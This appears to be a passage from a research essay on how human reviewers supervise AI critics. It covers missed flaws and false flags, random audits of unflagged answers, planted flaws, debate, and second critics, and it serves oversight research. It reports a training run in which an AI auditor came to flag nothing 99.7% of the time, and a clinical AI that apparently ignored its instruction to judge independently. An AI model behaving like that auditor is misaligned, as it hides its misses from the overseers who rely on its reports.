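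Yet a flag also makes expertise less necessary, because it gives the reviewer something to look up. If the critic flags a claim about when cells copy their DNA, for example, the reviewer can check it in any biology textbook. Without a flag, the reviewer has no reason to check, so a lack of knowledge seems likely to cause more omissions than commissions wherever a reliable reference exists.

### Planted errors in an AI judge's scores

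Dong and colleagues also tested whether their raters, whom they call experts, would notice when the AI judge was wrong. The experts first scored 12 videos without help, from 1 to 5 on ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of its scores by at least two points. An expert counted as catching a planted error if they rated their agreement at 1 or 2.

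Dong and colleagues use "false positive" for a score that is too high and "false negative" for one that is too low. For a critic, which looks for flaws, the terms would be reversed, because excessive praise misses a flaw and excessive criticism reports one that isn't there.

| Term in *EduPanel* | What is wrong with the AI's score | Closest reviewer error | Planted errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
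| False positive | Too much praise | Omission | 9 | 51% |
| False negative | Too much criticism | Commission | 17 | 40% |

The experts seemed slightly worse at noticing unjustified criticism, but this is only weak support for the argument for commissions, because the AI's mistakes in this study match the two errors poorly, especially omissions. The AI scored every quality, so the experts could see and dispute excessive praise, whereas an unflagged flaw gives reviewers no claim to dispute. The experts had also judged each video before they saw the AI's scores, so the AI could not have discouraged their first search for flaws.

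An expert who failed to catch an error did not necessarily accept it. The experts revised only 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% of those revisions moved toward the planted score. That is about 11 of 312 scores, or 4%. They revised a similar share of their scores, 17%, where the AI was right. They had already committed to a score, and may have ignored the AI's good advice as readily as its bad advice.

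The 11-point gap between the two catch rates is also weak evidence, because it comes from only 26 planted errors that varied in size. Experts caught 29% of the errors that changed a score by two points and 55% of those that changed it by four. If the errors of excessive praise happened to be larger, that alone could explain the gap.

### AI reviewers that use a warning tool

AI reviewers lean toward omissions in the closest comparison, Liu and Gao's October 2026 study of AI models that check code for security holes. In seven models they tested to confirm an earlier result, false assurances moved verdicts toward "safe" by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms moved verdicts 6 points *away* from "vulnerable". Across all 11 model configurations, false assurances lowered the detection of real holes by up to 19 points, while no false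 alarm significantly lowered accuracy. Most of the models seem to check alarms more readily than assurances. One model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, yet when Liu and Gao told it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. There were exceptions, as one model disputed assurances more often than alarms, and another, which called most code vulnerable, responded to neither. The parallel with people is also limited because a written assurance differs from a missing flag, and because the models had no experience of the tool's past mistakes to raise or lower their trust in it.

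## Ways of arranging the review that reduce each error

A team can reduce reviewers' errors without changing the critic, by changing what reviewers see, when they see it and who checks their work. Some changes reduce only one kind of error, as Skitka's training did for errors of commission but not omission. Others reduce one kind but increase the other, as adjusting the critic's length setting does.

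### Showing the evidence without the verdict

One way to prevent errors of commission is to hide the AI's conclusion and show only the material behind it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters recruited online judged whether single sentences from answers the company's Gemini chatbot had given real users were factually accurate. The test set had 1,918 sentences, and the answer key for each was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

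The assistant was a Gemini model trained to check facts in five steps. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict as the assistant's confidence.

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 80.6%. But the raters did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, getting 71.3% right compared with the AI's 60.5%. Sending only those 280 to people and keeping the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

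They then split raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output, along with warnings that it could be wrong. The table shows accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
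| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (implied) |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the search results with quotations raised overall accuracy significantly. The other five displays showed different combinations of quotations, reasoning, verdicts and the AI's confidence.

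Reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right and misled them most when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score changed little. Raters reached 84% when the AI was right and still did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score caused a statistically significant loss, but a verdict alone did not.

The better display therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If raters kept the accuracies in the table, they would do better with the full display than with the quotations once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. It was right far less often on these 280 sentences because the researchers had selected them for low confidence. Raters might have done better with the full display on easier sentences, but on those the AI alone did better than people with any kind of help.

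The quotations may have been harmless because they were often sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues point out that splitting the sentences by the final verdict hides this.

The split also doesn't show which error the raters made. A rater who agrees with the AI misses a flaw when the AI calls a false sentence "accurate", and commits an error of commission when it calls a true sentence "inaccurate". Jain and colleagues combine the two errors in both their main results and their appendix, so the drop to about 45% could come mostly from one error. They could separate the two without another experiment, because they have the AI's verdict and the answer key for every sentence.

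The benefit did not last into a later round, when raters from the same pool had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with confidence scores lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The study's best result was an overall accuracy of 91.3%, reached when the AI handled the cases it was confident about and a majority vote of raters with quotations decided the rest. Practice may also explain part of that result, because some of those raters had taken part before. In the later round, the same arrangement gave 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without.

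A critic could work similarly. For the "/safedir" function, it could display the line with startswith() next to Python's documentation on comparing paths, without labeling the line unsafe. But the critic would still choose which lines to display, and reviewers might neglect the others. The Gemini raters judged one sentence at a time, so the experiment could not test whether hiding the verdict affects how well people search the rest of an answer.

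### Judging the answer first

Having reviewers look for flaws before they read the critique is meant to reduce omissions, because the critique can't cut that search short. It may also reduce commissions, since a reviewer who has already worked out what abspath() does is better prepared to reject the false flag about "..". However, it takes longer, and reviewers may defend their first judgment against correct flags, as the experts in the *EduPanel* study may have done.

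The best trials of whether people should make their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's analysis come from medicine, and they do not show that judging first is better. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors worked through cases based on real patients. Some saw an AI's analysis from the start. Others wrote down their own diagnosis and next steps, then saw the AI's analysis and how it compared with theirs, and could revise their answers.

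Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before judging the case scored 85%. Those who judged first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher, and this difference was significant.

The AI scored higher than unaided doctors, so deferring to it was usually a good strategy, and the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), some doctors who diagnosed first still made errors of commission, giving up a correct diagnosis for an incorrect one that the AI suggested. Doctors who used the AI from the start did about as well as those who diagnosed first, and in some cases better.

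In the study by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the AI system. It had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. A critic that sees the reviewer's draft may likewise repeat the reviewer's mistakes, so the draft should stay hidden from the critic until the critique is finished.

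Neither study measured how often reviewers miss flaws in an answer, because the doctors were diagnosing a patient, not looking for every flaw in an answer. A direct test would randomly divide the answers into two halves. Reviewers would list flaws before seeing the critique in one half, and with the critique from the start in the other. The researchers would then compare how many flaws that the critic had not flagged were found by reviewers in each half. This test might still understate the benefit of judging first, since people who know a critique is coming may search less hard.

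Prompts that make reviewers think are a quicker alternative. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on people checking AI-written plans and drafts, and measured missed errors and needless corrections. A prompt about the plan's assumptions seemed to improve accuracy, but not uniformly.

### Reviewing a random share of unflagged answers

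An error of omission isn't visible in the finished review, so someone has to look for it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this when people read only some of the answers. A critic, which the paper calls the auditor, checks every answer, and every answer it flags goes to a judge, who may be a person. A program also sends each unflagged answer to the judge with a fixed probability ρ. The program makes this random choice after the critic has decided, and neither the critic nor the answer model can see it.

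Without random review, a critic that flags nothing would appear to have no misses. Something like this happened in one of Agarwal and colleagues' training runs, which did not use the protocol. Under a fixed set of rewards, the answer model's programs improved and the auditor came to flag nothing 99.7% of the time. When random review exposes a miss, the developer can penalize both models. Agarwal and colleagues have not tested the protocol itself.

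The answers that reach the judge are not a representative sample, because all the flagged ones are there but only some of the others. The remedy is to count each unflagged answer in the sample 1/ρ times. Suppose the critic flags 20 of 100 answers and the judge finds 12 of them wrong. With ρ at 10%, the judge also sees about 8 of the other 80, and finds one wrong. The estimated number of wrong answers is

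12 + 1 / 0.1 = 22

and the critic missed an estimated 10 of those 22, or 45%. Simply dividing the 13 wrong answers by the 28 that the judge saw would suggest that 46% of all answers were wrong, instead of 22%.

An estimate based on a single discovery is very uncertain. If *M* unflagged answers are really wrong, the standard error of the estimate is

√(*M*(1 − ρ) / ρ)

The next table applies this to the three batches of 1,000 answers from the earlier sections, with ρ at 10%.

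| Answers with a flaw | Recall | Unflagged answers with a flaw | Extra reviews | Flawed answers the sample should contain | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 80 | 86 | 8 | 27 |
| 20% | 90% | 20 | 80 | 2 | 13 |
| 2% | 90% | 2 | 95 | 0.2 | 4 |

In the last batch, the sample has an 81% chance of containing neither of the two flawed answers. To estimate the number of flawed answers with a standard error of about a fifth of the true number, a team needs a sample with roughly 25 of them, which would take about 12,000 extra reviews at the last batch's rate. Random review therefore works best when critics miss a lot, and a team with a strong critic has to pool its results over months.

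So far, the calculation gives the critic's misses. To estimate *reviewers'* omissions, a team can take a random share ρ of finished reviews and give the same answers to fresh reviewers who don't see the critique. If they find *k* real flaws that neither the critic nor the first reviewer reported, and they typically catch a share *d* of such flaws, then

estimated omissions = *k* / (ρ × *d*)

For example, if a 10% sample turns up 4 new flaws and *d* is 50%, the estimated total is 80 omissions. If the first reviewers found 40 unflagged flaws, their estimated miss rate is 80/120, or 67%. The sample should include answers that the critic flagged, since flags can distract reviewers from other flaws.

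The value of *d* matters a great deal. Fox and colleagues cite a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Changing who does the second review could therefore make a team's omission count about four times as high, though some of the additional errors might be false flags. Both kinds of reviewer miss flaws that are hard for people and AI alike. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast lesions that are difficult for both radiologists and AI.

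Reviewing a random sample of unflagged answers does not reduce errors of commission, because the judge may still accept the critic's false flags. A team could also have a second person review a random sample of the accepted flags.

### Planting known flaws and false flags

A team can measure its reviewers' miss rate by planting flaws that the critic does not flag, and their endorsement rate by including flags that the team knows are false. The planted flaws also give the value of *d* for the calculation above. Showing reviewers their results might make them more careful.

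The result depends heavily on which flaws the team plants, and a team that planted only typing mistakes would probably overestimate its reviewers' ability to catch other errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included several kinds of error. Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes or invented numbers and about 77% of those that used a number from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that violated the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

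Planted flaws can also look out of place. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), raters examined 50 contradictions that an AI model had inserted into research papers and judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. Reviewers who notice the poor fit may find such a flaw more easily than a natural one, although even a contradiction written by a person would disrupt the text around it.

False flags are easier to make realistic, because critics already produce them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel examined flags AI systems had raised on papers without planted errors. For the leading systems, the panel judged 30% of the flags about mathematics clearly false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. A team can collect such rejected flags and reuse them as checks, including many about mathematics, since those made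 up half of all the false flags.

Measuring an individual reviewer's error rate takes many checks. If a reviewer accepts a quarter of the critic's false flags, an estimate of that rate from 20 false flags has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and one from 100 has a standard error of about 4 points. Most teams will therefore learn more about groups of reviewers than about any one person.

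The checks may also change the error rates they measure. In the last batch of the table, only 0.2% of the unflagged answers have a flaw. Planting 20 more would raise this to about 2.3%, and people miss fewer targets when targets are less rare. This helps reduce omissions, but the measured miss rate will then understate the rate in ordinary work without planted flaws. Reviewers who expect more flaws may also start reporting ones that aren't there. Planted false flags could make the critic seem less precise, which may lead reviewers to dismiss its correct flags. The team also has to remove every planted item before using the reviews for training.

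### Making disagreement cheap

People tend to avoid the choice that makes more work for them. Beck and colleagues tested this in the same experiment. Workers saw a table from a report with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and marked the statement correct or incorrect. Half of the workers also had to find and enter the right number when they marked a statement incorrect.

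Those workers made fewer corrections, accepting more wrong figures but rejecting fewer correct ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out, with accuracy at 68% with the extra requirement and 66% without it. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and time on the task.

This balance reflects the share of wrong figures in the experiment, which was four of the seven that counted toward the score. If only one figure in ten had been wrong, needless rejections would have mattered much more, and the extra requirement might have raised accuracy noticeably. If nearly all had been wrong, the requirement would have lowered accuracy.

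Reviewers can disagree with an AI critic in two ways, and the review could make each easier. They can reject a flag by deleting it. If they have to explain every deletion but can keep a flag without doing anything, as in a pre-filled box, the design encourages errors of commission. Asking them to supply a test or a quotation for each flag they keep would reverse the incentive, at the risk of more dismissals. Reviewers can also add a flaw that the critic didn't flag, which usually means writing a whole comment. A button that lets them mark a line as suspicious and leave the explanation to someone else could reduce omissions but would probably produce more false flaws. Beck and colleagues suggest a similar division of labor, in which one group judges the AI's figures and another corrects those that the first group rejects.

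Choosing different reviewers can have the same effect as changing the workload. Workers with a less favorable view of AI caught more of the wrong figures but also rejected more of the correct ones. They were more accurate overall, but again, most of the figures in the test were wrong.

Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of workers, which made no meaningful difference. Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right, but this did not raise overall accuracy or stop the AI's reasoning and verdicts from misleading them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered more accurately when paid for accuracy, although they still deferred too much to AI advice that was usually wrong. The payment also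 led them to ask the AI for advice less often, which reviewers can't do when a critique is already on the screen.

### A second critic or an opposing argument

Adding a second critic reduces either omissions or false flags, depending on how the team combines the two critics' results. Suppose two critics review the batch of 1,000 answers, 20% of which have a flaw. Each critic has 60% recall and wrongly flags 3% of sound answers, and their mistakes are independent.

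| Rule | Flawed answers left unflagged | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 80 | 24 |
| Flag if either critic objects | 32 | 47 |
| Flag only if both object | 128 | About 1 |

Real critics miss some of the same errors and raise some of the same false objections, so both rules will achieve less than this. A critic that can see another's flags may repeat them, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that false alarms can then cascade. AI critics are also weak at noticing missing information, and adding a second one is unlikely to fix this. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI models checked answer keys with planted defects and caught added items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

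The second model can also check the first one's flags instead of looking for new flaws. Automated filters do similar work, with mixed results. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, a filter removed 62 of the 195 cases (32%) in which AI reviewers had rejected a correct program. The same filter had removed more than half of such cases in the study that this one repeated.

A third option is to let the answer model defend its answer, so that the reviewer hears both sides. This is a form of debate, which AI safety researchers have long proposed as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested it on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judges were five AI models rather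 than people, each weaker than the model it judged: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B, gpt-oss-20B, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5.

When Qwen3.5-35B, Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 judged solutions with a critic's help, the share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. The other two judges did no better with a critic. Their critics were no more accurate than the judges themselves, and the judges also checked less. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time. With a critic, it did so 16–31% of the time, and mostly summarized what the critic had written.

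These gains support having a critic, but they don't show that adding an opposing argument helps, because the comparison was with a judge who heard only the answer model. The researchers also tested the critic's opening statement without rebuttals. For the three judges that benefited, the results with and without rebuttals were statistically indistinguishable, and 94–99% of the verdicts were the same. So letting the answer model reply to the critic did not reduce either error.

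In the Gemini study, human raters who saw arguments for both "accurate" and "inaccurate" did no better than unaided raters, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. They were not misled, but they may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other display. The model had not been trained to argue for both sides, and such training might make the arguments more helpful.

| Arrangement | Error it targets | What studies measured | Effect on the other error |
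|---|---|---|---|
| Show evidence without a verdict | Commission | Higher accuracy for new raters, no gain for practiced ones | Effect on omissions unknown |
| Judge before seeing the critique | Omission | No overall gain for doctors | Some still adopted wrong advice |
| Review a random share of unflagged answers | Omission | No trial | No direct effect on commissions |
| Plant flaws and false flags | Measures both | Catch rates of 31% to 82%, depending on the flaw | May make reviewers report more false flaws or dismiss correct flags |
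| Drop the extra work for reporting a flaw | Omission | Fewer wrong figures accepted | More correct figures rejected |
| Add a second critic and accept flags from either | Omission | Calculation only | More false flags to endorse |
| Filter the critic's flags | Commission | 32% of false rejections removed | May delete correct flags |
| Add a reply to the critique | Commission | No change for AI judges | No change |
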